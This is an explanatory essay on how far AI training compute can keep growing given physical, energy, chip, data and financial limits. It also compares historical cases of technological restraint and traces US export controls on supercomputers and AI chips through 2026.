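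The American economy does not yet depend on the AI boom. In Furman's simulation, if the building stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which is well short of a recession. Shareholders would be hit harder, because seven companies account for about two-fifths of the value that American public companies have gained since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

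### How far physics allows computers to improve

Physics sets a minimum on the energy that ordinary computing uses. An operation is irreversible if nobody could work out the inputs from the result, as when a computer adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5. It has thrown information away, and in 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that discarding one bit must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

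Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Recent AI chips perform very roughly 10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, so each operation uses about 350 million times the minimum energy needed to discard one bit. A multiplication discards many bits, but even if it discards a thousand, it uses about 350,000 times the minimum. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes at least 28 gigawatt-hours on these chips. At the minimum energy for discarding a thousand bits per operation, it would take 80 kilowatt-hours, about as much as the battery of a large electric car holds.

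Ordinary silicon chips will reach a limit long before that, because they also lose energy in charging the wires between transistors and through current that leaks when a transistor is off. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu accounted for these losses in a 2023 paper, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, and estimated that the technology could become roughly 200 times more efficient than it was then. If efficiency doubles every two years, that gain would take about 15 years. A different technology might then take over. Reversible circuits, which keep enough information to undo each step, could in principle go below Landauer's minimum, though nobody has yet made them competitive with ordinary chips.

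None of this limits how many chips a company can run. A developer whose chips have stopped improving can still buy more of them if it can get enough electricity.

### Electricity, chips and data

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reviewed forecasts of how long developers can keep enlarging their training runs. According to data from the research group Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest runs had been growing about fivefold each year and had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025. The report's main estimate is that these runs could grow another 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits in energy, chips or data. It adds that five more years at the past rate would mean roughly 3,000-fold growth. At that rate, the two figures are only two years of growth apart, which suggests that even a large error in such a forecast would make little difference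 to when growth reaches those limits.

**Electricity.** Bengio and colleagues estimate that, on current trends, the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, that is as much as 3.4 to 13.6 million average American households use. Bengio and colleagues think the United States is building enough power capacity and enough connections between distant data centres to support runs of about 10 gigawatts. Electricity therefore probably won't stop growth this decade, although runs at the upper end of their range would need more than that.

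Continued growth looks more difficult after 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that companies will complete 183 gigawatts of American data centres by 2032, and that the whole programme will take $10.3 trillion of investment over eight years. If they ran constantly, those data centres would use as much electricity as about 155 million average households, more than the country has. Relative to the economy, the programme would be larger than the country's canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. His estimate includes many projects that companies have yet to build, so it may reflect their ambitions more than the state of the power grid in 2032.

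**Chips.** A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, so manufacturers cannot raise output quickly when demand jumps. Shortages have already raised prices. Carollo and colleagues found that memory chips and other data-centre inputs had become more expensive, and shortages probably also explain the premium that Anthropic pays for short-term computing.

For a time, one company can get around this by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single company owns between 10% and 40% of all data centre AI chips at any given time. But a company with 10% could increase its share only tenfold before it owned them all, which would take less than 18 months at fivefold growth a year. After that, the largest training run can grow no faster than the industry's total stock of chips. According to the review, chip production could still support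 100,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, by 2030. That is ten times what the trend requires, though all of this assumes that investors keep paying.

**Data.** Developers train language models on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The public internet holds about 10^13 tokens of high-quality text, and the largest training sets are already close to that size. Video could supply another 10^15 to 10^16 tokens, though a frame of video usually conveys much less than a paragraph of text. If video were as useful as text, training sets growing at their recent rate of 2.5 times a year would take five to eight years to exhaust it.

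Models can also produce their own training data. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Answers are harder to check in fields such as strategic planning, so errors may build up as each model trains on the previous one's output. Running out of text may therefore make progress more uneven, with the fastest gains in subjects that have checkable answers. Those subjects include much of AI research, or at least the programming it involves.

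### Steady gains at an exponential price

Even with enough power and chips, each improvement may require more resources than the one before. The computer scientist Ed Felten illustrated this with chess in a January 2018 post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. Under the Elo system used to rate chess players, a player rated 100 points above another should score about 64% against them. The ratings of the best programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power grew exponentially, by about 60% a year, and the efficiency of the algorithms also rose exponentially.

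A straight line of this kind means that each equal gain requires multiplying the inputs by the same factor. If every doubling of compute added 50 points, to use an invented number, a gain of 100 points would take four times the compute and a gain of 500 points would take about a thousand times. The last of those 500 points would take far more compute than the first, although it is worth no more on the rating scale.

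Felten used the example to argue against the idea that self-improving AI must lead to an intelligence explosion. If a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to its own intelligence, I, then dI/dt = kI and its intelligence grows exponentially. But designing better machines might be like chess, where an exponential increase in the input produces only a linear increase in performance. In that case dI/dt = k log I, and its intelligence grows only in proportion to t log t, which is barely faster than linear growth. He found this very plausible but did not claim to know it. Carollo and colleagues note that AI tools now speed up AI research, so the feedback exists. It is much harder to measure whether the speedup grows with each generation of AI.

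The chess example is weaker evidence about incentives. A 100-point lead gives the stronger player the same expected score, 64%, whether the players are beginners or champions, so a company that mainly wants to beat its rivals has as much reason to buy the tenth doubling as the first, if it can afford it. Steady improvement can also pass a commercially important threshold. The straight line in Felten's graph passes the level of the human world champion, and an AI that has just become reliable enough to do a job alone may be worth far more than one whose work a person still has to check.

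Developers also rely on scaling laws, which describe how a model's technical scores improve with more compute. These laws have held as models grew a millionfold, but they do not predict what customers will pay. OpenAI withdrew one large model, GPT-4.5, even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted.

Training runs cost about $500 million in computing at the start of 2026, and Bengio and colleagues expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. At an unchanged price per operation, a run 125 times larger would cost over $60 billion, and one 3,000 times larger would cost $1.5 trillion. Cheaper chips will reduce these figures, but companies could still run out of money well before the world runs out of electricity or silicon. Passenger aircraft may be a precedent. According to the review, their speed rose rapidly between 1930 and 1960 and then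 levelled off at about 500 knots. Engineers built faster ones, but few airlines found them worth the fuel, and laws against sonic booms over land also discouraged their use.

### When investors become nervous

In November 2026 some investors appeared to lose confidence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% early in the month and the technology-heavy Nasdaq entered a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak. The sell-off followed midterm elections in which voters backed limits on data centres, so it was partly a reaction to the prospect of new laws. According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in value in the third week of November and soon regained some of it.

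In that same week, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called the largest initial public offering in history. The shares closed 17% above their offer price on the first day. On December 4 the market fell again because of OpenAI's disappointing revenue and a delayed financial filing by the chip designer Nvidia. The main index of chip makers lost 6.4%, but Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% to a record, the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026) reported. Investors had become more selective, but a leading developer could still raise very large sums.

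Debt may limit growth more than share prices do. Large technology companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. The Bank of England put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the chip maker's products. The Bank warned that these commitments could become hard to meet if investors came to expect less revenue from AI, and that trouble in one market was increasingly likely to spread to others. It also thought the borrowing might be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would make further data centres more expensive.

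A crash could stop much of this building within months, far sooner than any physical limit. But the chips would still exist, and surviving companies or governments could buy them cheaply from bankrupt owners. If demand then recovered, so would the incentive to build. If spending levelled off without a crash, computing power would keep growing for a while, because companies that bought the same number of chips each year would add to their stock until the new chips only replaced those wearing out.

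The debts also give companies a strong reason to fight a compute cap. A company that has promised decades of payments on its data centres would still owe the money if a law forbade it to use them. A limit on new chips alone might meet less resistance from companies that already own many, because scarcity would make their existing chips more valuable.

### How long growth can continue

A simple calculation shows roughly when money would run short. Suppose that the largest training run cost $500 million at the start of 2026, that its compute continues to grow fivefold a year, and that the cost of an operation halves every two years. The cost of the largest run then rises about 3.5-fold a year. It reaches 1% of today's American GDP early in 2031, when the run is about 4,000 times larger than in 2026, and all of GDP before the end of 2034. Even if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year, the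 cost would reach 1% of GDP less than five months later.

Growth in training compute must therefore slow sharply, probably in the first half of the 2030s, or earlier if investors lose patience. But it need not stop. If developers spent a constant 1% of GDP on the largest training run and operations kept getting cheaper at the same rate, that run's compute would still grow about 32-fold per decade, even without economic growth. Growth would slow again if chips reached the limits of present silicon technology around 2040, though better algorithms would continue to make each operation more useful.

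These limits will slow growth for at least the next decade, though investors could ease the financial one by spending again after a crash. They are also unrelated to safety. Companies would slow down when they could no longer afford the next increase in computing power, whether AI had become dangerous at a thousandth of that power or was still harmless. Someone who wants development to stop at a particular level of risk therefore can't rely on the money running out at that level.

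## Valuable technologies that were held back in the past

If funding for AI won't run out at a safe level, someone would have to stop developers while they could still profit from continuing. People have held back profitable technologies before, contrary to the strongest form of the objection from incentives, which says that people always build what is profitable. But few of those restrictions cost anyone as much as a limit on computing would.

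### How researchers find cases

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects for advanced AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* to find cases in which someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Its researchers brainstorm, ask around and search the literature for candidates, then pick a promising one and work out how much value people gave up and why. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases and eleven groups of plausible cases not yet investigated, from airships to human genetic engineering.

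One of the three is geoengineering, here meaning spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, including at least tens of billions for a large country. Such a country would gain even if it paid the full cost alone. None has tried, partly because climate scientists and environmental groups have opposed research that might show whether it is safe. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an essay on protest and technology, describes a test flight that Harvard researchers planned in Sweden in 2021, which would have released no particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, demanded that the researchers cancel it, and about a month later Harvard's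 advisory committee put it on hold.

The estimated value of these technologies is enormous, but it is often unclear who would have collected the money. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the project's cases show strong resistance to temptation. For example, deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, which would have been worth billions or trillions of dollars to the world, but it is not clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much of that. If companies gave up only a small share of the value, the case is weak evidence of how they behave when their own large profits are at stake.

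*Paths Untaken*, Matthijs Maas's 2022 essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, gives a wider range of examples, including a ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, an early Soviet internet, and an American scheme to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communications. Maas later reported about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more analysis.

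Collections like these can make restraint look either rarer or more common than it was. Maas argues that they make it look rarer. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, while plans abandoned before anything was built leave little or no record. Later observers also tend to assume that a technology dropped by a government would never have worked.

But some of these technologies weren't economically worthwhile. Cost was one reason the nuclear-powered aircraft on Maas's list was abandoned. He attributes the decline of the early electric car to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine and wanted to go touring, but its batteries were also poor. A more basic problem is that both lists come from looking for cases of restraint, and neither includes a matching count of valuable technologies that people feared and built anyway. Without that count, even 160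 cases can't show how often restraint works, though one good case is enough to refute the claim that it never does.

Five cases have a clear enough record to compare in more detail. Four features seem likely to matter for computing: whether users had a substitute, whether outsiders could see violations, whether only a few producers made the technology, and whether those who abstained fell behind rivals.

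### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most refrigerators and air conditioners, propelled aerosol sprays and filled insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these chemicals would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers attacked the science, but the United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production, and they later agreed to phase out production entirely.

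The 1987 Montreal Protocol has held for almost four decades, and *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international body to oversee advanced AI, cites it as a precedent. But the economics were unusually favourable. DuPont, the largest CFC producer with a quarter of the world market, identified a replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. DuPont says it spent $500 million on developing substitutes in the few years after the agreement, a figure repeated in MIT Technology Review's *Sustainable Energy*. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international regulation offered DuPont a better market for the new chemicals. DuPont and its British rival ICI also helped shape governments' negotiating positions, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer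 Protection* (Falkner, 2005).

So the leading producer stood to gain a lot from the ban. The American response to climate change suggests how much this mattered. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compares the two treaties. Ronald Reagan was pleased to sign the ozone treaty, which the Senate had approved unanimously. George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases because he expected it to harm the economy, and he cited a 95 to 0 Senate vote in support. Sunstein gives much of the credit for the ozone treaty's success to American companies that led the work on substitutes.

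The ozone treaty contains a similar contrast. Methyl bromide, a pesticide, also destroys ozone, but its makers and American growers opposed a ban, scientists disagreed about the alternatives, and the United States pressed for exemptions. The main difference from CFCs was who stood to lose money, since the law and the environmental harm were much the same.

Atmospheric scientists can detect violations of the ban on CFCs by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising when they should have been falling. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon dropped again.

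### Supersonic flight over land

In the 1960s and early 1970s, sonic booms from test flights over American towns angered so many people that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the country in 1973. The ban has lasted more than half a century. Operators could apply for special authorisation, but DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026) reports that the agency has granted only four authorisations for flights over land.

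It is hard to tell how much the ban cost. The law firm DLA Piper notes that earlier attempts to relax it failed partly because manufacturers showed limited interest. This fits the evidence that few airlines found faster aircraft worth the fuel. The summary of costs and benefits in the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) estimates that a new rule would save about $2.4 million in paperwork, but it doesn't estimate the value of the flights that airlines might have sold.

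The ban also gave no airline an advantage over another, because it covered foreign aircraft such as Concorde. From 1978, the rules also prohibited flights to and from American airports from creating sonic booms at sea that reached the coast. The ban did not cover military aircraft, so the government could keep the use of supersonic speed that mattered most against its rivals.

The ban on supersonic flight over land is now ending. President Trump's June 2025 order, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, directed the FAA to repeal it. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) gives the deadline as 3 December 2025, but the FAA did not publish even a proposal until 2 July 2026. The proposal would let operators fly faster than sound if the pressure on the ground from their sonic booms stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot. A bill with a similar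 aim had passed the House of Representatives in March.

Better technology weakened the case for the ban. In February 2025, the company Boom Supersonic demonstrated that at the right altitude and speed, and in suitable weather, the atmosphere bends the shock wave back up before it reaches the ground. Competition also had some influence. The FAA decided not to wait for the international body that sets aviation standards, which doesn't expect to finish its own limit on booms in flight until 2031.

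The FAA said in 1973 that its real concern was noise, but it limited speed because nobody could yet control sonic booms reliably or say how much noise was acceptable. A compute cap would also limit something measurable rather than the harm itself, and it would face similar pressure once developers could argue that a large training run was safe.

### Nuclear power in Germany

Germany gave up nuclear power even though it was already earning money for particular companies. In 2010 the government extended the lives of the country's nuclear plants, a decision worth about €73 billion in extra profits to their owners, according to *Efficacy of AI Activism*. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan the following year, huge protests broke out, and Chancellor Angela Merkel, whose party was losing ground to the Greens, reversed the decision. The owners went to court, and one of them, Vattenfall, sought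 €4.7 billion in compensation. The last reactors closed in April 2023, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy much more expensive.

This phase-out is the clearest counterexample to the claim that nobody gives up a profitable technology. Korzekwa's doubt about who would have collected the money doesn't apply here, because the companies knew roughly how much they were losing and sued for it. Protest was only one cause. *Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates that protest raised the chance of the phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points, a guess based on a few hours of research.

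Korzekwa suggests that regulators can hold back so much value partly because they take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well and are rarely held to account for refusing something good. He also describes how restraint on nuclear power reinforced itself. Reactors were becoming cheaper with experience until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants, so engineers learned less about building them cheaply, and high costs became a further reason not to build. He estimates that safety oversight has made plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build.

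Germany could do without its reactors because it had other sources of electricity and could import more. A handful of companies owned all the reactors, and nobody could have hidden a working power station. Closing the reactors raised energy costs and made German industry somewhat less competitive. The restraint was purely national, since France kept most of its reactors, but a French reactor doesn't threaten Germany the way a rival's weapon might.

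### Nuclear weapons

Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. No one has credibly estimated the monetary value of what the others gave up, since the benefits are security and prestige, but many governments wanted the weapons badly.

Sweden could have built a nuclear bomb by the late 1950s. According to *Efficacy of AI Activism*, it formally gave up the project in 1968 because a small arsenal would deter little and might draw the country into a war, the welfare state needed the money, and public opinion had turned against the bomb. Kazakhstan inherited a large Soviet nuclear arsenal in 1991 and wavered for a while over keeping it. It had given up the weapons by 1995, after the United States supplied money and technical help and a popular movement forced the closure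 of the Soviet test site there.

The wider system for controlling nuclear weapons rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, and on control of nuclear fuel, which Berglas used as a precedent for limiting chips. Inspectors measure enriched uranium and plutonium at declared plants, but states have hidden other plants, as Iran did at Natanz until 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, while India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The system has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons considerably, but a determined state could still get one, even if it was poor and isolated.

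The leading powers never refrained from building nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work and the Americans would give up their bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons AI researchers have drawn from this, including the argument that a plan which locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let five states keep their weapons and asked almost all other countries not to acquire any.

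The two largest nuclear powers eventually agreed to limit their own forces, in treaties of 1987 and 1991. By then each had thousands of warheads, so it could give some up without leaving itself defenceless. A developer that agreed to stop enlarging its training runs would also keep the models it had, so such an agreement would be more like arms control between equals than like disarmament.

### Biological weapons

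The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 states agreed on a convention that banned biological weapons but had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. Korzekwa calls the Soviet programme the best example he can think of to show that governments will do something widely seen as unethical if they can keep it secret.

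Biological weapons programmes were easy to hide. Much the same equipment grows bacteria for weapons and for vaccines, and many countries have it. One government ran a large programme while bound by a treaty it had helped to write, and the programme stayed officially unconfirmed for about two decades.

The Americans, however, do not seem to have lost anything important by giving up biological weapons. They had nuclear weapons, which were a more reliable deterrent than germs that might drift back over their own troops, and the Soviet Union gained no evident advantage from cheating before it collapsed. This is evidence against the premise that whoever abstains is overtaken, at least for a weapon that is hard to use. But a country that secretly trained a much better AI could use it every day in its laboratories, companies and armed forces, so misjudging a rival in the same way could do far more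 harm.

### How computing compares

| Technology | Did a substitute exist? | Could outsiders see violations? | Was production concentrated? | Did abstaining cost a competitive advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes, and it was profitable | Yes, in air samples | Yes | Little |
| Supersonic flight over the US | Yes, slower aircraft | Yes | Yes | Little, since the ban covered every airline |
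| German nuclear power | Yes, other electricity | Yes | Yes | Some, through dearer energy |
| Nuclear weapons | For some states, an ally's protection | Partly | Yes, for the fuel | Often a great deal |
| Biological weapons | Yes, for nuclear powers | Rarely | No | Little, in hindsight |
| Computing for frontier AI | In part, smaller or specialised models | The buildings, but not easily their purpose | Yes, for advanced chips | Probably a great deal |

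The last column seems to distinguish the cases best, though five cases chosen because they show restraint can't prove which feature matters most, and some of the entries are matters of judgement. Where abstaining gave rivals little advantage, a rule could bind everyone in the market, including its leaders. Nuclear weapons gave their owners a real advantage, and the rule mainly restrained countries that didn't yet have them.

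Computing looks most like nuclear weapons because both involve a scarce input that only a few suppliers can make, facilities that are hard to hide, and rivals who fear falling behind. On this evidence, a limit on chips is more likely to keep the number of leading countries small than to make those countries stop. They might stop each other if they were frightened enough and could check what the others were doing, as the Americans and Soviets did to a limited extent.

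Some other differences make AI harder to restrain than nuclear weapons. Maas observes that states found it easier to abandon projects that took a long time, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing profitable along the way. An AI model can have millions of customers even if it is only half as good as its maker hoped, whereas an unfinished bomb is worthless. Public aversion and control by a single institution also made restraint easier in the past, and he finds both weaker or absent in AI.

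Korzekwa adds that most earlier technologies did harm roughly in proportion to how much people built. For example, someone who worries about nuclear waste will think two nuclear power stations are about twice as bad as one. If a single AI system could endanger everybody, a rule as successful as those on nuclear power would still be inadequate, because a few exceptions would be enough to cause disaster. This matters less for pacing, where even a limit that some developers evaded could cause a useful delay.

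He is more hopeful about social norms. A drug company that had infected volunteers in defiance of the rules might have lost its standing in medicine, and perhaps its business, a much heavier penalty than a fine. Building AI in defiance of regulation doesn't yet carry that kind of disgrace. Norms can also change quickly when a few respected people turn against them. The chemist Paul Crutzen broke a taboo among climate scientists by publishing a paper on geoengineering in 2006, and the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in the next two years.

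### Whether computing is too useful to restrain

None of the five technologies was nearly as widely useful as computing. Sotala and Yampolskiy found no precedent for permanently giving up a general, multi-use technology, and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman similarly argues in *The Coming Wave* that general-purpose technologies spread by default. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and imperial China turned away British machinery, but both eventually had to adopt what they had refused. *Efficacy of AI Activism* describes Suleyman's position and disputes it.

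*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and states might misuse AI, compares AI to cryptography because both consist of algorithms that run on ordinary hardware and have a very wide range of legitimate uses. It therefore predicts that governments will first try the kinds of control they have used on cryptography. That precedent is discouraging for a strict limit, since strong encryption is now in almost every phone.

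*Efficacy of AI Activism* replies that even if every such technology eventually spreads, that could take one year or three hundred, and even a short delay could be valuable. The essay also questions the comparison with electricity or the printing press, which it says came from individual tinkerers. A handful of very large companies build frontier AI, and a government can find them. This makes it easier to identify who would have to obey a rule, but large companies can also afford lawyers and lobbyists to resist it.

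Restraint rarely covers a whole technology. Nobody gave up aviation, chemistry, biology or nuclear physics, which are all extremely useful. Governments banned one way of flying, one group of chemicals and particular kinds of weapon, and the rest of each field carried on. A limit on AI could likewise apply to superintelligence and leave weather forecasts and accounting software alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, takes this approach. It permits and even encourages AI research for specific applications, as long as the research does not advance general cognitive abilities.

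Carlsmith also thinks that restraint can steer development as well as stop it, and that rules that allow harmless applications are more likely to win support. He mentions Anthony Aguirre's proposal to give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build "tool AI" instead. Carlsmith suspects that this would sacrifice more of AI's benefits than the proposal's supporters hope. If the most valuable AI is the kind that can take on any job without supervision, the proposal would forbid what customers and governments want most, whereas passengers without supersonic flights could still reach their destinations on slower planes.

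Restricting only one use of a technology also requires a way to tell that use from the others. Radar can measure an aircraft's speed from the ground, but a laboratory's purpose can stay hidden for years, as it did in the Soviet programme. Korzekwa thinks a data centre training an AI may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine. The draft treaty partly avoids this problem by also restricting the design of more powerful or efficient AI chips and advances in making them. Those restrictions would be easier to check, but they would also hold back many of the harmless uses the treaty is meant to protect.

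## Export controls on powerful computers from the 1990s to 2026

For decades the United States has required companies to get a licence before selling powerful computers to certain countries. These export controls are the closest thing to a test of whether the law can limit the power of computers. Officials had to express the limit as a number, find out who was buying, and keep the rule working as computers improved. But the controls never limited how much computing power Americans could use in their own country.

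### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

Officials in the 1990s wanted American companies to sell computers abroad without giving away the military advantage that the fastest machines provided. They measured performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, explained in *Export Controls* (1998) that this figure indicates a computer's raw speed but not how well it does any particular job.

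Until September 1993 the government counted any machine above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. The Clinton administration then moved the line to 2,000 MTOPS. From January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers according to the risk they posed. The third tier contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military customer there, or one above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian customer. The government then raised the civilian limit five times in six years:

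| Date announced or in force | Limit for civilian customers in countries such as China and Russia |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit rose 27-fold, doubling every 15 months on average, mainly because ordinary processors were catching up with it. According to IT World Canada, the government justified the 2002 increase by predicting that servers able to hold 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would become widely available early that year. Even if such a server performed at only the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS, each processor would account for about 5,900, almost three times the 1993 threshold for a supercomputer. A business server with two of these processors would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit.

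Buyers could also combine machines that were each below the limit. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. Berglas's proposed limit on chip speed has the same weakness.

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed limits on supercomputers obsolete, because mainstream computers were improving so quickly, and suggested indexing the limits instead. Indexing keeps a rule enforceable and can preserve one country's lead over another. It is much less useful against a danger that begins at a fixed amount of computing power, because the limit eventually rises past that amount.

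### Whether the old limits had become unenforceable

The 1996 rules drew heavily on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study of when such controls can work. Goodman and Wolcott updated it with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They argued that controls make sense only if important military problems need powerful computers, hostile countries have the skills to work on those problems, and something about the computers makes them possible to control.

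A useful limit must therefore be higher than the performance of machines too common to control and lower than the performance that the dangerous uses require. The bottom of this range rises as ordinary computers improve, and once it passes the top, no useful limit is left. In 1995 the Stanford researchers estimated the bottom at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and expected it to reach about 7,000 by 1997. They thought controls below that rising level would be too expensive and increasingly ineffective.

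The study had called the computers uncontrollable because they were available worldwide and governments had too few resources to control them, but GAO found that it lacked evidence for either reason. American manufacturers told GAO that they had lost no sales in third-tier countries to foreign competitors. Russia, China and India had built their own machines, but GAO believed these had limited capabilities, and its analysis suggested that third-tier countries couldn't freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from another supplier.

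GAO made similar complaints about later increases. It could not assess the reasons for the 1999 limits because the government had never clearly defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again asked for a more thorough analysis. By then ordinary servers had made the 1996 limit impractical. But officials had started raising the limits before anyone had shown this, at a time when American companies faced little foreign competition and stood to gain from every increase.

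### Controls on AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance levels and of equipment for making advanced chips. It tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, developed a weaker model called the H20 that complied with the rules, and China imported almost $18 billion worth. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later.

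Meanwhile the department had tried to close routes through other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, would have set up a worldwide licensing system. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule as dictating who could import advanced chips, how many they could have and where they could put them. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but replacing it took another 18 months.

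That delay left it unclear whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* repeats one industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in this period. At the end of May 2026 the department issued guidance that these subsidiaries did need a licence. However, the guidance let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they already had, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

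The US government, however, loosened its policy on direct sales. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, if the government received 25% of the revenue. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the government would collect this share through a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States on their way to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which it would review each application instead of presuming that such sales should be refused.

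China then held up the sales. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing wanted its companies to depend less on American technology. In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total, but should favour Chinese chips for inference. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported the first deliveries in August, when most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

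On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. In late 2026 the United States still appears to review each application and permit some sales, but neither Nvidia nor Beijing is allowing them on a large scale.

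### The rule on rented computing

Until a new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in foreign data centres legally. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

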